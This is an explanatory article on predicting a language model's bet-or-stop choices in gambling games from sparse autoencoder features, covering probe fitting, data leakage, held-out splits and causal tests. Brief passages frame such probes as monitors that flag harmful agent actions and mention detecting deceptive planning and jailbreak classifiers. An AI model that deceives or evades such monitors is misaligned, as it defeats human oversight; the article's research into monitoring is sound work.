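# Decoding a language model's choices from sparse autoencoder features: probes, held-out tests and causal evidence

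## What it means to decode a choice from sparse features

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and some of what it writes amounts to a choice. Suppose a model is playing a simple gambling game. The prompt includes its balance, the results of earlier rounds and the question of whether to bet again or stop. The next word the model writes is its choice. Decoding the choice means predicting that word from the numbers inside the model before the model writes it.

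Those numbers are hard to read directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite them as a short list of active features, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as Portuguese text or tax forms. A probe, a small statistical model, then takes the values of those features and returns a probability for each action.

Such a decoder could help with monitoring and explanation. An AI agent that runs code or moves money can do damage with a single action, and a probe that flags the action beforehand gives time to block it. If the features that predict a bet have readable meanings, they might also show why the model bet. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) lists both kinds of use among the hopes for SAEs, specifically preventing deception by autonomous agents and debugging unexpected behaviour, but calls the technique immature.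 *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) still lists as an open problem whether SAEs can reveal that a model is planning deceptively.

### Activation vectors and what an SAE does to them

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 successive layers and represents each token in the text as a list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes an update from that list and the lists at earlier tokens, then adds the update to the list. The list at one layer and one token is an activation vector, and the running total across layers is called the "residual stream". Researchers also read the outputs of the parts within a layer, but the residual stream is the natural place for a probe because all the information that earlier layers pass to later ones goes through it.

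The decision point is the token position where a study reads the vector, before the model writes its action. The vector holds only the information that has reached that position by the layer being read. Later layers can add information from earlier tokens, so a probe that fails at layer 10 may succeed at layer 20.

A single one of the 4,096 numbers rarely means anything by itself. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, set out as follows: the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, each concept has its own direction in the space of activation vectors, the distance along that direction gives the concept's strength, and only a few concepts are present at any one time. An SAE tries to recover those directions. It has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

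z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Here x is the activation vector and m is the number of features in the dictionary, typically many times the number of entries in x. The matrix W_enc has one row per feature. The dot product of a row with x is that feature's raw score, b_enc shifts the score, and the function σ sets most scores to zero and leaves the rest positive. The result is z, which has one non-negative value per feature. The decoder starts from a fixed vector b_dec and adds, for each active feature f, its decoder direction d_f multiplied by its value z_f. The sum x̂ is the reconstructed activation vector.

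SAEs differ mainly in σ. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest scores and sets the others to zero. The JumpReLU SAEs of Gemma Scope give each feature its own threshold and set scores below it to zero, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. The choice of σ affects the probe's inputs. He and colleagues point out that under TopK a feature can drop to zero merely because other features had higher scores, so they replace TopK with a threshold after training.

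Training trades two aims against each other. In Gemma Scope the quantity to minimise is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero values in z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second enforces sparsity, with λ setting the penalty on each active feature. This objective doesn't refer to bets, balances or choices. The SAE learns its dictionary from general text, so researchers don't know at the start of a study whether any entry corresponds to a decision in a game.

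The reconstruction error deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a probe on features has access only to the components of x̂, not to the part of x that the SAE failed to rebuild. The standard measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared error divided by the error from always guessing the mean vector. A low fraction can be misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that in many models a few huge values push nearly all of the variance into one direction, and an SAE that gets this direction right scores very well. The paper's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. If the model encodes its choice in what the SAE missed, a probe on the features cannot find it, though a probe on x might. The effect is much milder in Gemma Scope 2,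 where the unexplained fraction outside the main direction is about twice the overall fraction.

Delisle and Tan also compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. In five of their models, between 47% and 63% of the features in one dictionary had a close match in a second. So "feature 4,217 predicts betting" is a statement about one dictionary, and another training run might divide the same information differently.

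### What the public dictionaries supply

Training SAEs at scale takes a lot of computing power and storage. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activation vectors. They released more than 400 SAEs, with over 30 million features in total, so that others need not repeat the work. Llama Scope offers 256 SAEs, covering four positions in each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers at two dictionary sizes. Gemma Scope 2 extends Google's series to the Gemma 3 models, and the Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for seven models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

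| Suite | Language models | Features per SAE | Active features per token | SAEs for chat versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, some layers of 27B | 16K to 1M | varies by SAE | 9B only, three layers |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 32K or 128K | about 50 | none |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3: 270M to 27B | 16K to 1M | about 10 to 150 | all models |
| Qwen-Scope | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 32K to 128K | 50 or 100 | Qwen3.5-27B only |

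The last column matters for choices because a model that plays a game on instruction is normally a chat model, while many of these dictionaries come from the base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3. Where no chat dictionary exists, the base one often works on the chat model too. Lieberum and colleagues replaced vectors inside the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with SAE reconstructions. This made its text predictions slightly worse, and base SAEs did almost as well as SAEs made for the chat model. Llama Scope's SAEs also transferred well, except at the last layer, but neither test examined decisions.

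Text length is also worth checking, because game transcripts can grow long. He et al. trained sparse autoencoders on passages of 1,024 tokens and found that reconstruction error was about 12% higher towards the end of 8,192-token texts.

For work on behavioural traits, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs with 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active at a time.

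Public dictionaries often come with a verbal label for each feature, which another language model writes after seeing the passages where the feature fires most strongly. These labels are guesses. He and colleagues checked a sample of their features by hand and could find no pattern in about 10% of them. They also note that the passages where a feature fires most strongly may not represent what it does at low values, which a probe also uses.

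### From feature values to a probability

The standard probe is logistic regression. It gives each feature f a weight w_f, adds up the weighted values together with a constant b, and squeezes the total s into a probability:

s = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_k z_k

p(bet) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Fitting the probe means choosing b and the weights so that the predicted probabilities match the choices in the training data as closely as possible. A positive weight pushes the prediction towards "bet" and a negative one towards "stop".

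Here is an invented case with three features. Feature A fires on talk of winning back losses, feature B on warnings about running out of money and feature C on exclamation marks. Fitting has produced the weights 0.9, −0.8 and 1.2, and the constant −0.2. At one decision point the values are 2.0 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for C. Then

s = −0.2 + (0.9 × 2.0) + (−0.8 × 1.5) + (1.2 × 0) = 0.4

and p(bet) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)), which is about 0.60, leaving 0.40 for "stop". Feature C has the largest weight and contributes nothing here, because it is silent.

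Setting B to zero in the formula raises the total to 1.6 and the predicted probability of a bet to 0.83. This changes only the probe, a formula that someone fitted from outside the model, and leaves the model's own computation as it was. The result is therefore no evidence that the model would bet more often without B.

The same formula works on raw activation vectors, with the 4,096 activation values in place of the feature values. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found no consistent gain in accuracy from using SAE features instead. The features are appealing because a person can interpret them.

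### A fact about the game and the model's coming action

Most work on probes decodes facts. For example, the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled include labels for whether a headline ran on the front page and whether an athlete plays basketball. "The balance is low" is the same kind of label. Anyone can work it out from the transcript, and it would be the same if a different model were playing.

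To label the model's coming action, the researcher has to run the model, see whether it writes "bet" or "stop", and attach that answer to the activation vector from the decision point. If the model picks its words with some randomness, as chat models usually do, the same prompt can produce identical activation vectors but different answers. When the model bets 70% of the time on a prompt, no probe can be right more than 70% of the time on that prompt.

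The decision point also determines how informative a successful prediction is. In its last step, the model turns the final layer's activation vector into a score for every possible next token, and this step is linear apart from a rescaling. A linear probe on that vector, read just before the word "bet", more or less repeats what the model is about to do. Features from late layers can have the same problem. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tested which features in Llama-3.1-8B have a decoder direction that points to a coherent group of output words. Almost none did in the first layers, and more than half did in the last one. A last-layer feature that predicts betting may therefore do little more than promote "bet" as the next word. Predicting the choice from an earlier layer, or from a token before the model starts to reason in writing, is more informative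 and gives a monitor more warning.

Decoding a choice is easy to confuse with decoding a fact that drives it. If a model stops in 80% of the rounds where its balance is low and bets in 80% of the rounds where its balance is high, a probe that detects only whether the balance is low or high can predict the action with 80% accuracy. That probe has decoded a fact the researcher already knew. To count as decoding the choice, a probe has to predict the action more accurately than the balance alone does.

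### Three claims that need different tests

Reports of a successful probe tend to slide between three claims.

The weakest claim is that the choice is decodable, meaning that the activations predict the action better than a stated baseline on data not used for fitting. Testing this requires held-out decisions, a fair baseline and an honest account of the uncertainty, but no intervention on the model. Decodability is enough for a monitor, provided that the held-out decisions resemble the ones it will be used on.

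Explaining a choice also requires showing that the model uses the decoded information to make it. A model can keep track of its balance because it will have to repeat the figure in its answer, and a probe will find the balance there even if the decision does not depend on it. Accurate prediction therefore isn't enough to show that the model uses the information. Researchers have to remove the information from the running model, or replace it with the information from a different situation, while keeping everything else the same, and see whether the choices change. They also have to make an equally large but unrelated change for comparison, because any large enough disturbance can alter what a model writes.

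The third claim is that a single feature is causal, meaning that changing its value changes the choice. Liu and Deng describe the basic operation as setting the value z_f to zero while holding the rest of the model's pass over the text fixed, which amounts to subtracting z_f d_f from the activation vector at that layer. One can also raise the value and see whether the choice moves the other way. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, a test of how well AI agents find features for given concepts, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) score selectivity and causal effect separately. The first score measures how selectively a feature fires on the right texts. The second measures how adding the feature's decoder direction changes the model's output, compared with adding a random direction of the same length. They also check separately whether the text has degenerated. For a choice, the outcome to measure would be the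 share of bets.

The second and third claims do not imply each other. If a dozen features and the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct all encode the model's balance, removing one of those features may change nothing even though the model relies on the balance. Conversely, adding a large multiple of a feature's decoder direction may make the model output "bet" even though that feature is inactive in ordinary play and has no part in the model's usual decisions.

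Such gaps are unsurprising given the structure of the SAE. In Liu and Deng's terms, a feature's encoder row reads from the activation vector and its decoder direction writes into it. A probe uses z, the encoder's output, whereas changing a feature's value affects the model through the decoder. Training an SAE to reconstruct activation vectors doesn't guarantee that a feature whose value predicts the coming choice also writes something the later layers use to make that choice.

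## Fitting the probe and choosing the features

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), Lee, Shin and colleagues had the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B play three gambling games that lose money on average. On the slot machine, the model starts with $100 and either bets or stops in each round. A bet pays three times the stake 30% of the time, so it loses 10% of the stake on average. The investment game offers a safe exit and three gambles with the same average loss but increasingly variable results. The mystery wheel resembles roulette, but the prompt omits the odds.

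The probes in this study mostly predict how the model bets rather than whether it bets. One label, betting aggression, is the share of its balance the model stakes. Extreme betting indicates whether that share is at least half. Loss chasing is the relative rise in the share after a loss, with falls counted as zero.

For Gemma's slot machine task, the study has 12,246 decisions and a dictionary of 131,072 features. With more than ten times as many features as decisions, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels, even random ones, so a good fit to the training data doesn't show that the features predict Gemma's choices. The fitting procedure has to limit the probe's flexibility, and the score has to come from decisions not used in the fit.

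### From activation vectors to a held-out score

Encoding the activation vectors from all the decision points gives a table with one row per decision, one column per feature and a label column. Some rows are held out as test data, and every later step that learns from the labels uses only the training rows. Lee and colleagues use five-fold cross-validation, which runs the whole fit five times, each time with a different fifth of the data as the test set. They keep all rounds of a game in the same fold.

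Next, Lee and colleagues deconfound the label, because betting aggression rises as the balance falls even when the bet stays the same. A $10 bet is 10% of a $100 balance but half of a $20 one. The researchers train a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict the label from the balance and the round number, subtract its prediction from the label, and train the probe to predict the remainder.

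They then keep the 200 features whose rank correlation with that remainder is strongest. Rank correlation compares only the order of the values, so a single enormous bet can't determine which features make the list. Kantamneni and colleagues, whose labels have two classes, instead keep the 16 or 128 features whose average values differ most between the classes. Both rules score each feature separately, so the list can fill with near-copies of one feature and omit another that helps only in combination.

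Standardising a feature means subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. This matters because of the penalty in the next step. Ridge regression, the usual choice for a numerical label y, picks the constant b and the weights w_f that minimise

Σ (y − b − Σ w_f z_f)² + α · Σ w_f²

where the first sum runs over the training decisions. The second term pulls the weights towards zero, and α sets how hard. For a bet-or-stop label, logistic regression replaces the squared error with minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the actual choice.

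Lee and colleagues set α to 100, but the effect of that penalty depends on the scale of the features. If a feature is uncorrelated with the others, ridge multiplies its unpenalised weight by S/(S + α), where S is the sum of the feature's squared deviations from its mean. Gemma's slot machine has roughly 9,800 training rows, so a standardised feature has S of about 9,800 and its weight shrinks by 1%. An unstandardised feature that equals 1 in one row out of a hundred and 0 elsewhere has S of about 97, and its weight shrinks by about half. Since SAE features are usually zero, standardising them can determine which ones the penalty suppresses.

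Many studies tune α. They split the training rows again, fit the probe with each candidate α on one part and compare the results on the other. Then they refit the probe with the best α on all the training rows and score the test rows once. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each method this way. Lee and colleagues fixed both α and the number of features, so they didn't need to split the training rows again.

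Choosing features before splitting the data can inflate the held-out score. Suppose all 32,768 features in the study's Llama dictionary were pure noise, and someone chose the 200 most correlated with the label across all 2,064 of Llama's investment decisions before splitting the data. By a rough calculation, the probe would then explain about 40% of the variance in the "held-out" decisions, which is higher than any real score in the table below.

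Lee and colleagues measured a related leak in their own data. For a yes-or-no version of loss chasing on Llama's mystery wheel, the score was 0.779 when the random forest was fitted to every label, including the test labels, and 0.293 when it was fitted to only the training labels. Gemma's score on the same game fell from 0.482 to 0.108. The scores for betting aggression hardly changed, so a researcher who checks only one label may miss a leak.

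### R-squared, AUC and balanced accuracy

Those scores are values of R-squared, the standard measure for a numerical label:

R² = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

Here ŷ is the probe's prediction, ȳ is the mean label, and the sums run over the test decisions. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the mean scores 0. R² can be negative on held-out data, because a badly fitted probe can predict worse than the mean does.

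R² depends on how much the label varies, because that variation is its denominator. Loss chasing varies little in the investment game, and its R² there is only 0.007 for Gemma and 0.021 for Llama. Yet the yes-or-no version of the label, which ignores the size of the rise, remains predictable in the same game. Pooling different contexts can raise R². On Gemma's slot machine, the betting-aggression probe reaches 0.167 over all prompts, but a refit gives 0.063 on the prompts without an instruction to set a goal and 0.153 on those with one. More training data may explain some of the pooled probe's higher score, but if Gemma bets more under one kind of prompt, a probe can also score higher just by distinguishing the two kinds.

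For two-class labels, Kantamneni and colleagues use AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen decision to bet higher than a randomly chosen decision to stop. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The two decisions can come from different states, so a probe can raise its AUC by telling the states apart. The model in the earlier example bets in 80% of its high-balance rounds and 20% of its low-balance rounds, with equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only whether the balance is high or low has an AUC of 0.80 over all rounds and 0.50 within either group.

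Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bets and the share of stops that the probe predicts correctly. It requires a threshold above which the probe predicts "bet". Plain accuracy is misleading for rare actions. If all-in bets make up 1% of decisions, a probe that never predicts one is right 99% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 0.5.

Both measures can still make a monitor for rare actions look better than it is. A probe that catches 80% of all-in bets and raises a false alarm on 5% of other decisions has a balanced accuracy of 0.875, and its AUC would typically be about 0.96. But in 10,000 decisions with 100 all-in bets, it raises 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Anyone planning to act on the alarms also needs to know the ratio of correct to false alarms.

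### How much of the betting the features predict

The scores below come from layer 22, after the removal of balance and round number.

| Model and game | Decisions | Loss chasing | Betting aggression | Extreme betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, slot machine | 12,246 | 0.059 | 0.167 | 0.051 |
| Gemma, investment | 5,735 | 0.007 | 0.203 | 0.013 |
| Gemma, mystery wheel | 8,948 | 0.107 | 0.072 | −0.022 |
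| Llama, slot machine | 45,551 | 0.106 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Llama, investment | 2,064 | 0.021 | 0.268 | 0.307 |
| Llama, mystery wheel | 57,220 | 0.145 | 0.070 | 0.027 |

(The loss-chasing scores use only decisions that follow a loss.)

Most of these R² values are reliably above zero, but all are small. An R² of 0.167 means that the probe's typical error is √0.833, or 91%, of the error from guessing the mean. That is a 9% improvement, using 200 features and several thousand training decisions. For Llama's investment game, an R² of 0.268 corresponds to an improvement of about 14%. Some of the remaining error may come from random sampling, which no probe can predict, but nobody could use these probes to forecast an individual bet with any confidence. Lee and colleagues call them weak monitoring signals, which seems right.

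On Gemma's slot machine task, the record of the game, which is available without looking inside the model, predicts more than half of what the features predict. A probe on the game record scores 0.140, one on the features 0.167, and one on both 0.205, so the features add about 0.065 to the score from the record alone.

The best-predicted label also changes with the game. Betting aggression is predicted best on the slot machine, though only narrowly for Llama, while loss chasing is predicted best on the mystery wheel for both models. A researcher who tried only one game might have concluded that the model encodes one habit and not the other.

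Lee and colleagues repeated the fit at layers 8, 12, 22, 25 and 30 to check that their results didn't depend on a lucky choice of layer 22. They compared each layer's lowest score across 13 combinations of model, game and label. Layers 22, 25 and 30 scored within 0.001 of one another, and 22 is the earliest of the three. This comparison uses the same decisions as the table, so it isn't an independent test, but because the three layers nearly tied, choosing layer 22 can't have inflated the scores much.

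For betting aggression on the slot machine, Gemma's score rises from 0.059 at layer 8 to 0.090 at layer 12 and 0.167 at layer 22, then drops slightly, while Llama's stays between 0.101 and 0.116 throughout. Since the information in Llama is as easy to read at layer 8 of 32 as at layer 30, it may well be a fact about the game so far, such as a run of losses, rather than a decision the model has reached.

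### Sparse features against raw activations

An SAE discards part of the activation vector, so a probe on its features should do no better than a probe on the raw vector when clean data is plentiful. Features may help when data is scarce or flawed. If a few of them correspond to the right concepts, a probe limited to those might need fewer examples and be less likely to fit misleading patterns.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on their 113 datasets under four conditions. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, flipped up to half of the labels, and tested on data that differed from the training data, for instance in language. The baselines were five methods applied to raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

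They also guarded against lucky results, since a researcher who tries many methods can find one that does best on the test data by chance. They picked the best baseline on validation data, recorded its test AUC, then added SAE probes to the options and picked again. With ample, balanced data, they picked an SAE probe on 14 datasets, and average test AUC fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, adding SAE probes did not improve average test AUC at any setting. Validation data is unreliable in the other two regimes, so there they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

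A feature that fires on "living room" detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French, because it does not fire on the French phrase. A feature that predicts betting under one wording of the prompt could likewise fail under another.

Earlier, in October 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* that SAE probes slightly outperformed probes on raw activations. They used a single dataset and took each feature's maximum over all tokens of the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues took the same maximum on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But their raw-activation probes still used only the last token. When those probes also used every token, through a learned weighting, the share dropped to 8.7%.

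The same problem affects Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They added up each feature's values over the whole text, recorded only whether the total exceeded 1, and fitted logistic regression. On jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic language, the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are real cases with the share of real cases that are flagged, exceeded 0.8. This beat word counts and a raw probe, but the raw probe again had only the last token. They also tested whether the features predict that a model will answer a question correctly. That label, like a bet, depends on what the model does. A fair comparison for such labels gives both probes the same tokens, which happens automatically when a study has a single decision point.

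Researchers disagree about what to conclude about SAEs from the negative results. A Google DeepMind team trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak. Probes on a handful of SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar data but generalised less well to the new jailbreaks than probes on the full activation vector, the opposite of what the team had expected. Samuel Marks, a co-author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, replied that such experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. He argued that even a flawless SAE might therefore give no advantage. He would accept the experiment as a fair test of interpretability if a person read the features and decided which ones the probe could use.

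Marks's point is a good defence of SAEs as descriptions of a model, but it gives no reason to expect better predictions from them. A researcher who only wants to forecast bets should start from the raw activations. Another commenter in the same discussion suggested that predicting the model's own future behaviour would be a better test than sorting texts by a human concept. The gambling study includes one such comparison. On Gemma's slot machine, raw activations improved R² by 0.059 over a detailed game record of 65 variables, and SAE features improved it by 0.044. When the test data contained only unfamiliar states, the improvement from raw activations was still 0.059, but the improvement from SAE features fell to 0.002.

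Features do offer a quick way to spot flaws in a dataset. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a feature for punctuation separated the classes with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They later found the same flaw with an ordinary probe, by checking which tokens it scored highest in a large body of text. In a blog post about the work, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels say that using the SAE was considerably easier in practice, and that the ordinary probe would probably miss a flaw that was only its second or third strongest cue. A gambling study could have such flaws too, for instance if "stop" were always the last option in the menu.

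### Whether "the features the probe uses" is a stable list

Inspecting a probe's features is useful only if a slightly different fit would pick out roughly the same ones. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) checked this for a probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer factual questions truthfully or deceptively. They fitted logistic regression without a penalty, listed the 30 features with the largest weights, and repeated the fit with three increasingly strong penalties. They measured the overlap between lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

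| Penalty | Jaccard index with the unpenalised list | Features in common, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| weak | 0.62 | 23 |
| medium | 0.43 | 18 |
| strong | 0.07 | 4 |

Accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100% throughout. Two probes with similar accuracy can therefore lead to almost entirely different accounts of what influences the model's choices.

The cause is correlation between features. Suppose two features always have the same value and the best prediction needs a total weight of 1. Without a penalty, weights of 1 and 0 predict exactly as well as 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2. A ridge penalty leads to 0.5 and 0.5, because that split has the smallest sum of squares. A penalty on absolute values, which Kantamneni and colleagues use for their SAE probes, is the same for every split between two non-negative weights, so the data don't determine which feature ends up on the list.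 Real features are rarely exact copies, but among thousands of them, many will be close.

Tiwari and colleagues concluded that the list of features isn't well defined unless one arbitrarily fixes the penalty, so their main analysis replaced logistic regression with a direction that has no penalty to tune. This makes the list reproducible but not necessarily correct. A study that keeps logistic regression could at least refit it across folds and penalties and report only the features that recur, though that list would still hold for only one dictionary.

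Lee and colleagues tested stability across games by counting how many of the 200 features selected for betting aggression in one game were also selected in another. On Gemma, the slot machine and mystery wheel share 135 features, the slot machine and investment game share 112, and the mystery wheel and investment game share 121. On Llama, the same pairs share 25, 28 and 11. Sets of 200 features drawn at random from the dictionaries would share about one feature or none, so the overlap is far above chance on both models.

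That comparison is too generous, however, because only a small fraction of a dictionary's features are likely to fire at the decision point of a gambling prompt, and two lists drawn from that fraction would overlap by chance far more often. The gap between the models is also hard to interpret, as Gemma's dictionary is four times the size of Llama's and was trained by a different method. Shared features do not imply a shared rule either. When Lee and colleagues fitted a probe on one of Gemma's games and applied it to another, it did worse than guessing the mean.

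### An SAE trained to predict the action

So far the SAE has come from general text, with no information about the choice. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained theirs differently. They studied a small transformer that plays the Game of Hidden Rules, in which the player sorts coloured shapes into four buckets and has to discover from accepted and rejected moves which bucket each shape belongs in. Their SAE minimises

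‖x̂ − x‖² + β · Σ z_f + α · ‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

The first two terms are the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. In the third, ℓ is the list of the agent's scores for its possible actions, G is a linear formula that predicts those scores from the features, and α is 0.1. This third term was meant to make the features keep information relevant to behaviour.

Tan and colleagues evaluated the result by finding, for each concept, such as "bucket 2", the features that fire mostly when it is present. They then measured the share of the concept's decisions on which at least one of those features fires, and averaged this share over stricter and looser cutoffs for "mostly". The score was 1.000 for the chosen bucket and 0.824 for the shape of the chosen object.

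The perfect score for buckets partly confirms that the SAE's training worked. The bucket is half of the agent's action, and the training had already pushed the SAE towards features from which a linear formula can recover the action. The score does not show that an SAE would have isolated the bucket without that training, or that the agent's own activations single it out. It also does not count false alarms: at a required precision of 80% per feature, the concept was present on only 51% of the decisions where any of the bucket's features fired.

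The problem could become more common, because Kantamneni and Engels would like SAEs to be trained with losses that reward good performance on practical tasks. A simple control is to train a second SAE on the same activation vectors with α set to zero, and compare how well each SAE's features predict the choice on held-out decisions.

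## Holding out games, states and contexts

A held-out decision can be new to the probe in several ways. It may be a round left out of training from a game whose other rounds were included, a round from a new game with balances the probe has been trained on, or a choice made under instructions that were not in the training data. These are all reasonable tests, but they support different claims.

Within a single slot-machine game, the prompt in round 7 lists the results of rounds 1 to 6, so it repeats nearly all of the prompt from round 6, and the two activation vectors are probably very similar. The bets may be similar too, since a model that has bet $10 five times in a row will often bet $10 again. If round 6 is in the training data and round 7 is in the test data, the probe can do well by matching one vector to the other, even if it has learned nothing that applies to another game.

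| Kept whole on one side of the split | What test rows can still share with training rows | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random rows) | Games, states, prompts, task | The probe fills in missing rounds of known games |
| Games | States, prompts, task | It predicts new games played from the same prompts |
| States | Prompts, task, perhaps games | It predicts choices in new situations |
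| Prompt conditions | States, task | It predicts choices under new instructions |
| Tasks | Only what the games have in common | It predicts choices in a different game |

(A prompt condition is one particular combination of instructions.)

The right split depends on the planned use. A monitor for one game under one fixed prompt only needs a split by playthrough. A claim that the model "represents risk-taking" should be tested on at least new prompts, and preferably on a new game.

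Splitting rows at random doesn't always inflate the score. Lee and colleagues did this in one sweep over layers, so rounds of the same game could fall in both the training and test sets. The random split scored higher than their standard split by game in only one of the ten comparable combinations of model, game and label, and the difference was 0.004. A likely reason, at least for Gemma's slot machine, is that a probe with 200 weights can't memorise 1,596 games, though it could memorise a smaller number of recurring states.

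### A probe that memorises states

In a hypothetical experiment, a model can bet or stop in each of 100 states, which differ in balance, round and history. A separate coin toss has fixed its choice in each state. Researchers run the model 20 times per state, which gives 2,000 rows, and it makes the same choice every time it is in a given state. Because the choices were set at random, knowing the choice in one state doesn't help predict the choice in another.

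A random split puts 1,600 rows in the training set and 400 in the test set. On average, 16 of the 20 repeats of each state end up in the training set, and the chance that a given state is missing from it is about 0.2²⁰, or one in a hundred trillion. The probe therefore only has to match each test state to the choice that went with it in training. A linear probe with enough features can do this. If it has 200 features, and the feature vectors of the 100 states are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), every pattern of bets and stops has a set of weights that reproduces it, and the probe scores close to 100%.

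If 80 whole states instead go in the training set and the other 20 in the test set, the numbers of rows stay the same, but the expected accuracy is 50%, because the coin tosses for the test states are independent of those for the training states. A single run can land some way from 50%, since the probe gets all 20 repeats of a state right or all of them wrong, and 20 coin tosses often come out 12 to 8.

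A milder version is closer to real data. Suppose the model follows a simple rule in 80 of the states, betting when its balance is above $50 and stopping otherwise, and does the opposite in the other 20, which are scattered at random. The balance alone predicts 80% of the choices. A memorising probe reaches 100% on random rows, so it appears to add 20 percentage points to what the balance predicts. But it can't be expected to beat 80% on unseen states, so it adds nothing to the balance.

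Splitting by game still leaves identical prompts in both the training and test folds. Lee and colleagues started every slot-machine game with $100 and an empty history, and played each of 32 prompt conditions 50 times with the model choosing its own stakes. The first rounds of Gemma's 1,596 games therefore contain only 32 different prompts, and identical prompts should give identical activation vectors apart from rounding. These first rounds make up 13% of the 12,246 decisions, and each one in the test fold has about 40 copies in the training folds.

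### Deciding when two states are the same

In a designed experiment, the researchers write the states and know which rows belong together, but in free play the model's bets produce the states. A slot-machine bet can be any whole number of dollars from $5 upwards, so after a few rounds the balance can be almost anything. If "the same state" means the same balance, round and history, nearly every later row has a unique state, and a split by state can leave near-copies of test rows in the training set. For example, the test set might contain a balance of $86 in round 5 after two losses, and the training set a balance of $85 in the same round with the same history.

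One remedy is to sort states into coarse groups, such as balances of $20 to $39 after a loss, and keep each group entirely in the training set or the test set. Balances of $39 and $41 can still be split between the two sets, so it helps to drop any training row within a few dollars of a test group. Groups of equal width also treat the step from $10 to $20 like the step from $210 to $220, although a $10 bet is all of a $10 balance and half of a $20 balance. If the label is a share of the balance, group widths that grow in proportion to the balance make more sense. Full histories are harder to group, so a study might group by balance, round and current run of wins or losses instead, provided it reports that choice.

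The width of the held-out groups also changes what the score measures. Withholding narrow groups tests whether the probe can interpolate between neighbouring balances, while withholding every balance above $150 tests whether it can extrapolate. If the score keeps falling as the groups get wider, the probe depends on having close neighbours in the training data. Researchers can easily pick a width that inflates the score by accident, so they should choose the groupings before seeing any scores and report results for more than one width.

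The random forest that removes the effect of the balance from the label has to predict for balances it was not fitted on, which makes the corrected label noisier. Withholding late rounds also withholds long prompts, because every round adds a line to the history. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes perform poorly on long contexts and multi-turn conversations, so a drop in performance on late rounds may be due to prompt length rather than the state.

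### The gambling study by game and by state

Lee and colleagues ran both kinds of split on Gemma's slot machine, first with the short game record as the baseline and then with the 65-variable record.

| R² on Gemma's slot machine | Split by game | Split by state |
|---|---|---|
| Short game record | 0.1400 | 0.1452 |
| SAE features | 0.1674 | 0.1610 |
| Short record and features | 0.2046 | 0.1903 |
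| Gain from adding features to the short record | 0.0646 | 0.0451 |
| Gain from adding features to the 65-variable record | 0.044 | 0.0024 |
| Gain from adding raw activations to the 65-variable record | 0.059 | 0.059 |

When the test states are new, the features keep about 70% of their gain over the short record. Their gain over the detailed record is only 0.0024, far below the 0.017 that Lee and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest gain that would count.

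The two comparisons are consistent if, in new states, the features mostly contribute information about the game so far, which a more careful record also supplies. The rest of the gain seems to depend on the same states appearing in training, as with the memorising probe that appeared to improve on the balance. So the split by game supports only the claim that Gemma's features help to predict its bets in the kinds of situation already sampled, not that they carry a general signal of how much Gemma is about to stake.

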